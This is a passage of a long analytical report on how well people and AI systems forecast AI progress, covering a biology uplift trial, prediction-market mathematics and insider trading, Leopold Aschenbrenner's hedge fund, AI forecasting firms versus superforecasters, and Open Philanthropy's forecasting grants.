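The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. That holds for the success rates, but the virologists' largest error was about novices rather than AI. They expected nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is to learn.

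The order reverses for how much AI would multiply success. The virologists' medians imply a gain of about a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling, though these ratios of medians only approximate what a typical member of each group believed. In percentage points, the expected gains were similar, at ten for the virologists and eight for the superforecasters. So the superforecasters predicted this trial better, but it isn't clear that they understood AI's contribution better.

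The trial could not measure that contribution precisely because only nine people completed all three tasks, four with AI and five without. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, a range that includes every forecast in the table. The trial gives stronger evidence against the predicted success rates. If each of the 77 people with AI had the 16% chance of success that the superforecasters expected, four or fewer successes would occur less than 1% of the time.

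Other measures suggest AI did help a little. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members kept cells alive, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results and could not rule out that AI had no effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and people in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

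The differences between the groups of forecasters are also uncertain, and none was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts to imitate asking other people, the superforecasters still had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts, in more than three-quarters of cases. A superforecaster lead is therefore more likely than not, but there was only one trial, and a habitually cautious group would also have come out ahead in it.

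### From the trial back to the danger

The same 77 people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier biological-risk study. o3 had since passed the virology test, which the earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The second group consisted of different people answering a slightly broader question, so the estimates are not necessarily inconsistent. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt that experts' estimates will rise as far as their conditional forecasts imply once the condition is met.

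The trial's result changed people's forecasts slightly. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates were also much closer together than before, unlike in the XPT. Hard evidence may persuade people better than debate does, but these forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may just have moved towards the group's view.

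As in the XPT, the most accurate forecasters did not see the danger very differently from the group as a whole. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, initially gave a median estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That difference is small compared with the spread of the full group's estimates, a quarter of which were 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more.

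### Which group has the better record

Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. Both superforecasters and specialists expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did. The AI specialists made smaller errors on the XPT's benchmarks, which is a modest reason to prefer specialists on questions about dangerous capabilities, although those specialists were not biologists. Superforecasters were slightly more accurate than specialists about measured effects in the biology trial, the only one of the two trials that included superforecasters. Independent AI forecasters were not a separate group in either trial, so neither tested whether their success at forecasting benchmark scores carries over to measured effects.

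These results are useful partly because the errors run in opposite directions. The forecasters expected too little from AI on the virology test and too much in both trials, so a consistent lean either way would have been wrong at least once. The next such test may be a repeat of the biology trial with newer models. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

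## Profits from forecasting AI: markets, funds and firms

Hypermind's forecasters stood to win an average of about $80 each for four years of predictions about an AI benchmark. Someone who can predict AI well might earn more by betting on outcomes, investing in companies or selling forecasts. People have tried all of these, and a few have made millions. Their profits are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because people can get rich by luck or go broke despite forecasting well.

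### How a better probability becomes money

On a prediction market, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly a probability. In an invented example, a contract on a company releasing a new model within three months costs 40 cents, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 55%. With a 2-cent platform fee, she pays 42 cents for a contract she values at 55 cents. Her expected profit is 13 cents, or 31% of her stake.

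She can't buy many contracts at that price, however. Other traders might offer 1,000 contracts at 40 cents and another 1,000 at 48 cents, with no more for sale below 55 cents. She then expects to make $180 on a total stake of $920, with a 45% chance of losing all of it, which is poor pay if the forecast took her a week.

Her profit depends on how much more accurate she is than the price. Let $m$ be the price and $q$ her probability. If there are no fees, the stake that makes her money grow fastest in the long run is a fraction $\frac{q-m}{1-m}$ of everything she has, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Her money then multiplies by

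$$\frac{q}{m}\ \text{if the event happens, and by}\ \frac{1-q}{1-m}\ \text{if it does not}$$

In the example, the trader stakes a quarter of her money and ends up with either 137.5% or 75% of what she started with. The logarithm of either ratio is the market's log score minus her own, so a trader who follows this rule gets richer exactly as fast as she outscores the market price. Someone who is much more accurate than AI researchers will make nothing if the market is as accurate as she is.

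The wait matters even more for questions about the distant future. An expected gain of 31% is excellent over three months, but over five years it is 5.5% a year, and over ten years only 2.7%. If a safe government bond pays 4%, the forecaster should buy the bond instead of the ten-year contract, even though she is right and the market is wrong, so nobody has much reason to correct the price.

Prices for unlikely, distant events are especially unreliable. If a contract on some AI disaster within ten years costs 5 cents and the true chance is 1%, a sceptic can bet against it by paying 95 cents for a 99% chance of $1. The expected gain is only about 4% over the decade, so the price could stay five times too high. Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on stakes. Traders can also sell early if the price moves in their favour, but then they have to predict when other people will change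 their minds. Contracts on human extinction have a further problem, because anyone who bet on it could not collect if it happened.

### Betting on AI, with and without inside knowledge

Monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research figures cited in *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. Those figures cover every subject, including sport and elections, and the share that concerns AI is unclear. Manifold, the other well-known platform with many AI questions, mainly uses play money, so accurate forecasters there gain reputation more than profit.

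None of the three platforms seems to have published a separate accuracy record for AI questions. The tournament evidence suggests that markets and well-run polls are about equally accurate in geopolitics. AI markets have an extra complication because many of their questions are about what a handful of companies will announce, and thousands of employees already know the answer.

Some of those employees have apparently used it. OpenAI fired one for trading on confidential information, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. An analytics firm, Unusual Whales, had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. Some flagged accounts will have belonged to lucky guessers, but luck is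 unlikely to explain 13 new accounts making the same bet within hours.

The largest alleged profit involves an employee of a different company, Google. US authorities charged the employee with using company data to win over $1 million on Polymarket (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). The case apparently involved search data rather than an AI model.

Trading by insiders makes market prices more accurate, which helps people who use the prices as forecasts but don't trade. Banyan Hill reports that prediction markets run inside companies such as Google and Ford cut forecasting errors by as much as 25% compared with experts, partly by collecting what employees knew.

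For an outsider who trades, though, insiders can turn a correct forecast into a loss. Take someone who rightly puts the chance of a release this week at 30% and offers to sell contracts at 40 cents. If the release is coming, an insider always buys. If it isn't, an ordinary trader buys half the time. The chance of a release, given that somebody has accepted the offer, is

$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 0.5}\approx 46\%$$

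The outsider expected to make 10 cents a contract but loses 6 cents. These figures are invented, but the effect occurs wherever some traders know the answer. It is probably strongest for product launches and benchmark records, the AI questions that resolve soonest.

### What Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted

An AI forecaster who wants to bet more than a few thousand dollars can buy shares instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner did this on a larger scale than anyone else who became known for forecasting AI. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and that June, as an independent forecaster, he published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness".

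Aschenbrenner's essay argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He based this on extending trends in computing power and in the efficiency of AI software, and he set out the chips, electricity and money it would require.

His spending forecasts held up well in the first year. He expected investment in AI to double annually from about $150 billion in 2024, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $320 billion in 2025, although not all of it on AI. He overestimated the size of the largest training clusters. His trend implied about 300,000 top-end chips by mid-2025, but the largest known clusters had between 100,000 and 150,000.

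He also expected one company's annualised AI revenue to reach $100 billion by mid-2026. Todd's figure for Anthropic in September was around $65 billion. The forecast was wrong, though at the rate revenue was growing, it was only months too early.

Two years after the essay *Situational Awareness* appeared, Edison (2026) graded eight of its major predictions in a scorecard of the same name. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade, was clearly wrong. Edison admits that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the scorecard's text, so it is a rough guide. The prediction that made the essay famous is not due until the end of 2027.

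### The fund's returns

Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund in 2024, also called Situational Awareness, with no professional investing experience. It bought into companies that would supply the AI boom, such as chip makers, data centres and power producers, and took a private stake in Anthropic. These are its reported returns:

| Period | Situational Awareness | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | +47% | US shares (S&P 500) +6%, technology hedge funds +7% |
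| All of 2025 | +193% | |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | |
| July 2026 | −67% | Technology hedge funds −10% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% | Two rival technology funds +34% and +35%, to July |

The figures for early 2025 come from PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*, those for July from Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff*, and the nine-month return from Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. The return for all of 2025 is less certain because its source is *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, from a German investment site.

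The last three rows are consistent with one another. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*, £100 invested in January became £539 by the end of June, then fell to about £189 by the end of September. January investors had still nearly doubled their money, but anyone who joined on 1 July had lost almost two-thirds of it. Later investors may have had more money in the fund than early ones, because the fund was much larger by July.

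Regulatory filings show how fast the fund grew, though people often misread them. Large US investment managers must report certain holdings each quarter on Form 13F. Arkolith, which compiles these filings, shows the fund's total rising from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $13.7 billion in March 2026. Equibles' *Situational Awareness LP* gives $20.3 billion for the end of June, an 80-fold rise in 18 months. The returns in the table would have multiplied an investor's money by about 16, so most of the growth probably came from new investors, borrowing and the way the form counts options.

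The form counts an option at the full value of the shares it controls, even if the option cost far less. In March 2026, about $8.5 billion of the $13.7 billion was in put options, which gain value when shares fall, on AI chip companies, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F*. It would therefore be wrong to read the total as a bet on AI shares. Fortune (2026) warned that month that the filings also leave out short positions and foreign shares.

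### How the fund nearly failed

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that the fund had about $45 billion in assets and eight employees at its peak. In late July, AI shares fell and the banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral. The fund then sold nearly all its public shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at a 10% discount. Days earlier, Aschenbrenner had invited investors to add money.

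The fund had tried to protect itself with short positions, which are bets that shares will fall. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, it began July with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for every dollar of its own capital. If technology shares had all dropped together, profits on the short positions would have offset losses on the shares it owned. Instead, two of its big holdings, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55% to 65%, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%.

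Borrowing accelerates such losses. If the fund starts with $100 of capital, $160 of shares and $100 of short positions, a 30% fall in the shares and a 10% rise in the shorted stocks would lose it $58. It would then have $42 of capital and $112 of shares. Its shares per dollar of capital would have risen from $1.60 to $2.67, making it much riskier even though it had bought nothing. The German report puts the fund's exposure at about $4 per dollar of capital, which may reflect a different counting method or a later point in the month.

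In a letter quoted in Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, Aschenbrenner compared what followed to a bank run. Traders knew what the fund owned and expected it would be forced to sell, so they sold first. He later said the fund would have lost at least 50% even with better management, so most of the damage came from the investments themselves and the rest from the forced sale.

### Does the fund's record show forecasting skill?

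Aschenbrenner's fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, while technology hedge funds gained 7%, or about 11% when multiplied by 1.6 to allow for borrowing. A general rise in technology shares therefore does not explain the fund's success. Aschenbrenner chose shares within the AI boom much better than professionals with far more experience did.

But Aschenbrenner may have been skilled or lucky, and two years of returns can't separate the two well. The fund held a few large positions that all depended on companies continuing to spend heavily on AI. Even thirty shares may amount to little more than one bet, and benchmark forecasts that rise together present the same difficulty. Managers who make extreme bets also end up at both the top and bottom of rankings. People heard of Aschenbrenner because he was at the top in June, while a manager who lost everything in 2025 on an equally bold bet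 on a different theme would be unknown.

The July losses don't show that he was wrong about AI, either. The Decoder notes that the building boom he predicted is happening, and that investors had started to doubt whether it would pay off. This supports the essay's forecast but doesn't fully excuse the fund's losses. Share prices already reflect what other investors expect, and by 2026 they had had two years to read his argument. To profit from it, he needed to know something more, such as when they would become nervous.

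He seems to accept this. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* quotes his November letter, in which he wrote that many predictions had come true, "and yet we also learned how wrong we could be". The fund has since paid off its loans. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* lists about $530 million of shares in its filing for the end of September, plus options. The largest holding, the data-centre company SharonAI, fell 58% in October, though the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned it.

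The letter also contains forecasts that readers can soon check. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027, and the leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of that year. For Anthropic alone, the fund's more cautious scenario is $420 billion and its less cautious one is $1.2 trillion. Analysts expect the company to take in $130 billion over the whole of 2027.

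Those figures measure different things, as IBTimes UK notes, but they still disagree. Assuming Anthropic's annualised revenue started 2027 at $90 billion and grew at a constant percentage rate to $420 billion by the end of the year, the company would take in about $214 billion during the year. Aschenbrenner still owns a stake in Anthropic, so he has an incentive to persuade others as well as to be right.

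### From $10,000 a forecast to $8

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA tournament, sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of the expense comes from agreeing on exactly what the question means.

Several newer firms sell forecasts made by AI. They generally start with an ordinary language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and add a program that splits the question into parts, has copies of the model search for information on each, and combines their answers into a probability. Mantic, a British start-up, also buys data that the public models can't easily access. Preseen is trying to score news pundits so that its system can give more weight to the reliable ones.

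Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking the system built by FutureSearch, another of these firms, how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. These similar answers show that the machines' forecasts were sensible, but not that they were right. The two systems may also agree partly because they read the same websites.

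The firms can practise on past events in a way that people can't. They give a model only the news available before an event, check its prediction, change the instructions and try again. This is a fair test only if the model's training data stops before the event, since otherwise the model may reproduce the outcome from that data.

It isn't clear that any of these firms has a lasting advantage. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, won a forecasting contest in September (described below) with a system on which he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

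### Trading gains that people tell stories about

One of Preseen's developers made the most famous profit of 2026, turning $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. He multiplied his money by about 55,000, not the 100,000 reported by Astral Codex Ten.

Luck could produce a story like this if enough people tried. In a series of fair bets, nobody has more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money by 55,000, whatever strategy they use. If a million people each gambled $35 as aggressively as possible, about 18 of them could make such a fortune without any skill, and the rest would go unnoticed.

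Skill is still the more likely explanation. Very few people gamble like that, and a system from the developer's firm came second out of 173 in a Metaculus contest that spring, which is independent evidence of ability. A full list of his trades would settle most of the doubt. It would be strong evidence of skill if it showed thousands of small, profitable bets rather than a handful of enormous ones.

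FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, a much more ordinary result. It is less likely to have been noticed only because it was the best of a very large number of results, but it is too small to be strong evidence of skill. Someone with no skill who placed 100 even-money bets of $1,000 each would finish at least $6,000 ahead about three times in ten.

Neither result shows how much money accurate forecasts could earn in the long run. When Astral Codex Ten asked the Preseen developer whether he could multiply his money by as much again, he said no. He explained that the easy money on Kalshi was limited, that his system had taken it, and that other people's systems were starting to compete for what was left.

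### Machines against the best human forecasters

Three contests allow a comparison between these systems and skilled people, and by mid-2026 all of them had the two groups close together.

ForecastBench is the only one that includes superforecasters. Some of its questions come from public data, such as share prices and conflict records, and others from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best of them, from a firm called Cassi AI, was also one of the first systems to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms.

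"Statistically indistinguishable" is a modest claim. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system the figure is 14%, a result also compatible with the system being somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

The larger weakness is still that the human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions from the systems' forecasts. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

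Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had made this objection a few months earlier, along with several others. It argued that many of the questions favour machines because they depend on looking up data, and that developers enter so many systems that one will eventually beat the human score by chance. It added that the benchmark does not measure some of what superforecasters do for clients, such as working in teams, updating forecasts and deciding what to ask.

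These are good objections, although Good Judgment has an interest in making them. One of its arguments was that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions from prediction platforms, but that lead had gone by July. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel had expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2033. AI has only matched the superforecasters, not beaten them, but all three dates now look rather late.

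Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having bots and people answer the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions it set for bots, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then combined each side's forecasts and compared them. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25 (95% range −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 a year earlier.

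Metaculus builds these scores from the log score, so they can be roughly converted into differences in probability. The bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did in 2025, and about 1% lower in 2026. The professionals won on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by wider margins.

The professionals' lead looks larger when forecasters are compared individually. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, though their leads over the best two bots were too small to rule out luck. A client who wants a single adviser might still prefer a good human. Pooling helped the bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals' combined forecast, while pools of two to ten bots scored about −2.

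The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest, open to anyone, in which people and machines compete over about four months. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Metaculus users, who had underestimated AI before, did so again in July when they gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer round. Liang's bot won it on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

Luck has a large effect on the results of a Cup with about fifty questions. Only two of the ten best humans from spring were in the top ten partway through the summer round, along with two of the AI systems. Skill clearly matters too, because with hundreds of entrants, chance alone would rarely have kept even one of those ten humans there. The humans who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

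de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls the Cup results closer to exhibition matches than stringent tests. He is a skilled forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and he now thinks they are close. He also works with Preseen, so his change of mind is not disinterested, but he gives a plausible reason for it. People use judgement partly because proper analysis would take too long, and in half an hour a machine can do research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

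### What cheap forecasts do to the value of human ones

An AI that only matches a superforecaster still does a lot of damage to the superforecaster's business if it costs $8 instead of $10,000. It also lets customers ask questions that were too expensive before. A company choosing between twenty plans would never have paid for twenty human forecasts, but it can now compare all the plans in an afternoon.

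People can still add something to a machine's forecast if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine have the same average squared error, $\sigma^2$, no consistent lean either way, and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors. Averaging the two forecasts gives an error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the human reduces the squared error by 10%. That would be worth $10,000 to someone deciding whether to build a power station, but not to most customers. The benefit will shrink if machines keep improving, or if human forecasters rely on the same machines for their research, as many already do.

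Trading will probably become harder too, because a machine can search hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find one mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Prize money already reflects greater interest in bots. People in the summer Cup shared $5,000, while a contest for bots alone offered $50,000.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human forecasters keep an advantage on questions that take years to resolve, although competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this. Astral Codex Ten's writer asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, and their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is spending heavily to bring such a treaty about, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at.

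He has a point about AI, even if it sounds like an excuse, as he more or less admits. Superforecasters are not a high standard for predicting AI progress, since those in the XPT gave only a 2.3% chance to a gold-level Olympiad result that came true. The contests between people and machines mix AI questions with elections, oil prices and other topics, and none has reported a separate result for AI. Until one does, people who specialise in predicting AI may still have more to sell than generalists.

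## Grants for forecasting and the dispute over their value

Charity, rather than bets or clients' fees, paid for some of the contests and surveys that showed how accurately forecasters predict AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the Metaculus AI tournament and supported LEAP. Its main forecasting grants total about $44 million, and it made most of them before there was much evidence of how well the recipients could predict AI. In early 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, and forecasters argued publicly about whether the money had improved any decisions.

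### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting projects since 2015, and its staff often predict how their grants will turn out. The Forecasting Research Institute received the most, about $18.2 million. The first large award, $6.3 million over three years, dates from December 2022, according to *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The award paid for a new forecasting platform and tests of different forecasting methods. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes another $10.1 million over three years from February 2025, partly for research on how to estimate existential risks and spot early warning signs.

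The institute also received smaller sums for particular projects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* reports a $1.07 million grant for a panel of AI experts, evidently LEAP. Open Philanthropy also awarded a $75,000 prize for the report on the XPT.

Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus totalling $11.9 million, nearly all of it to develop the platform. A laboratory at the University of Maryland received $8.0 million to build two more forecasting platforms, meant to answer policymakers' questions (Open Philanthropy, *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*). RAND, the policy research organisation, received $3.4 million to spend as its president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. He chose to build a forecasting platform to inform RAND's own work (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*).

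AI forecasting firms received much less. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic AI Forecasting Research* lists a $610,000 grant to Mantic. Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*, which copies the funder's description, lists a $356,000 grant to FutureSearch to automate the writing of forecasting questions.

These are the totals by purpose:

| Purpose | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
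| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus, the Maryland laboratory, RAND | $22.6 million |
| Research | Forecasting Research Institute | $18.2 million |
| Software and AI forecasters | Mantic, Sage, FutureSearch | $1.5 million |
| AI forecasting tournaments | Metaculus, Hypermind | $0.8 million |
| Forecasts on a chosen topic | Good Judgment | $0.5 million |
| Workshops for UK policymakers | Swift Centre | $0.2 million |

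The table is incomplete. One participant in the 2026 argument put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, several million more than the table lists for that year. The table also excludes at least $6.1 million for Epoch AI. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* shows that Open Philanthropy counted its support for Epoch as work on AI risk.

The grant descriptions rarely name a decision-maker who had asked for a forecast. The three Good Judgment grants that Open Philanthropy lists, for forecasts on power-seeking AI, bird flu and COVID-19, come closest. If the funder counts as the customer for these and for the AI tournaments, such forecasts received $1.2 million, or about 3% of the total. Adding RAND's platform, which at least had a definite user, raises the share to about 11%. A forecaster who commented on the funder's plans in 2024 thought the superforecasters' review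 of power-seeking AI hadn't been very useful.

### What the funder knew about accuracy

The largest grants mostly came too early for accuracy on AI to have decided who received them. The table compares the main awards to three recipients with the evidence on AI forecasting that existed at the time:

| Award | Recipient | Evidence on AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021, $8.0 million | Maryland laboratory | Steinhardt's contest had opened a month earlier |
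| May 2022, $5.5 million | Metaculus | Steinhardt's first results were a month away |
| December 2022, $6.3 million | Forecasting Research Institute | Hypermind's forecasters had badly underestimated MATH; the XPT had no results yet |
| April 2023, $3.0 million | Metaculus | Prieto had not yet published his analysis of the Metaculus tournament |
| April 2024, $2.75 million | Metaculus | Prieto had found that the tournament crowd scored far below Metaculus's usual level |
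| February 2025, $10.1 million | Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP had not started, and the institute had not published the XPT's accuracy results |

The 2024 award is the most revealing, because Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* credits Metaculus with "a strong forecasting track record". This was fair for the site as a whole, but the crowd had done much worse on the AI tournament. The funder can't have overlooked this, since Prieto had by then joined its two-person forecasting team (Tereick 2024, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*).

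The grants may still have been reasonable. Superforecasters had a good record in geopolitics, and nobody could establish a record in AI tournaments until someone funded one. Research on forecasting can also be worth funding when it shows that the forecasters were wrong. But the funder was assuming that skill in other subjects would carry over to AI, or that research would improve forecasting there. By February 2025 there was already some evidence against the first assumption, because Steinhardt had shown in 2023 that the XPT's benchmark forecasts, especially the superforecasters', were probably too low.

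### The Forecasting Fund closes

Coefficient Giving made forecasting an official focus area, with its own staff, only in early 2024, and two years later it was still planning to expand the area. Its *Request for Proposals* invited applications until 6 February 2026 for AI systems that make forecasts or support sound reasoning. The funder planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned.

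The fund stopped operating on 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it will continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure.

Outsiders can only guess why Coefficient Giving cut back the programme. The request for proposals predicted that AI would soon match or beat the best superforecasters, which might explain a loss of interest in paying for human forecasts, but the programme was meant mostly for AI forecasts. Perhaps Coefficient Giving wanted forecasting projects to compete directly with other work on AI risk. One participant in the 2026 argument welcomed the change because he assumed this would happen.

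Some of the funding will probably continue. The former Manifold trader who led the criticism welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to grant at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027. If the estimate of $15.9 million for 2025 is right, that would be a cut of up to about two-thirds.

Small groups may find it harder to adapt. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, from an organisation that develops forecasting tools, reports that two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and then the Forecasting Fund, "both closed fairly quickly". EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will support forecasting, but its main purpose is AI safety and governance, so forecasters who work on other subjects will have less chance of support from it.

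### The case against further funding

The critic had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on real-money markets. He pointed out that his criticism went against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimated that the effective altruism movement, which includes Coefficient Giving, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he said it could not name decisions that were demonstrably better as a result. He argued that other charities can point to hens that no longer live in cages or to people who didn't die of malaria.

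His figure is a guess, and he later said he might add up all the grants and investments. The grants in the first table come to less than half of it, and adding Epoch's would bring the total to only about $50 million. Other donors and investors may account for the rest, but nobody seems to have published a full count. His argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because $50 million is also a lot to spend without a clear result.

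He also compared forecasting to blockchain, as a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it could solve. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, funders would pay teams to answer important questions instead of building more platforms. The grant record supports him here, since about half the money went to platforms. The 2026 request for proposals also supports him, because it listed evidence of demand from decision-makers as a point in an applicant's favour but named it as one of the two criteria that successful applicants were least likely to need.

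*Why forecasting fails decision makers* gives a practitioner's view of the same problem. Its writer had asked dozens of policy officials about forecasting platforms' reports. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them, and others hadn't heard of the platforms. But he also described demand that funders had failed to meet. Civil service trainers and the Bank of England had wanted workshops, and he couldn't raise the money to run them or to keep going through the six months that procurement would take. He is an interested party, and Open Philanthropy did give the Swift Centre $200,000 for such workshops. Still, his experience suggests that the funder may have chosen the wrong forecasting projects, not that forecasting is useless.

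One reader made this point with seatbelts and childproof medicine caps, which were useful but spread only after campaigns and laws. The trader replied that people quickly adopt products that are really useful, as they did chatbots, and that people should avoid a start-up that blames its failure on marketing. Chatbots are a poor comparison because their users notice the benefit within minutes, whereas an official who uses a better forecast may never learn which mistake it prevented.

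The same reader argued that the money already spent shouldn't affect the decision. If $100 million has produced only $10 million of value, but another $10 million would raise that value to $30 million, the new grant is worth making. That is correct, but a poor return so far is a reason to doubt that the next grant will do so much better.

### When a forecast is worth paying for

An accurate forecast can still leave a decision unchanged. In the earlier example, a £10 million safeguard against £200 million of damage is worth buying if the chance of extremely rapid AI progress is above 5%. Suppose officials put that chance at 3% and commission a well-calibrated forecast, which has a 20% chance of raising their estimate to 8% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 1.75%.

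Let $B$ be the damage prevented, $C$ the cost of the safeguard, $p$ the current estimate, and $p_i$ the estimate after result $i$, which has probability $P(i)$. The forecast is worth

$$\sum_i P(i)\max(0,\,p_iB-C)-\max(0,\,pB-C)$$

At 8%, the officials would buy the safeguard and expect to gain £6 million. The forecast is therefore worth £1.2 million before anyone knows what it will be. If it could only move their estimate to 2% or 4%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it was. (These figures are invented.)

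To show that a forecast mattered, a funder needs to know what the decision-maker would have done without it. The simplest way to find out is to ask officials to write down their intended choice before they see the forecast. A randomised trial in which only some officials receive forecasts would be better. An economist who took part in the dispute said she was planning a trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

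She also knew of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year. She expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts, so their combined spending does not by itself justify a few million dollars of grants. Nobody has measured what share of that spending forecasts inform or how much more effective they make it. If they inform 1% of the $100 billion and make that share 1% more effective, they are worth $10 million a year, but if both figures are 0.1%, they are worth $100,000.

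### Influence that outsiders can't check

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied to the trader at length, saying that the institute's research had informed AI companies' safety policies, senior US national security officials and government agencies in the US and UK, but that he could reveal few details. The trader answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

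The institute has shown its confidential case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the studies' value. The funders can reasonably take this evidence into account, but others have to treat it as weak because they can't tell whether a forecast changed a policy, supported one that officials had already chosen, or led only to a meeting. An independent reviewer could give outsiders better evidence by interviewing the officials in confidence and publishing only the number of decisions that had changed.

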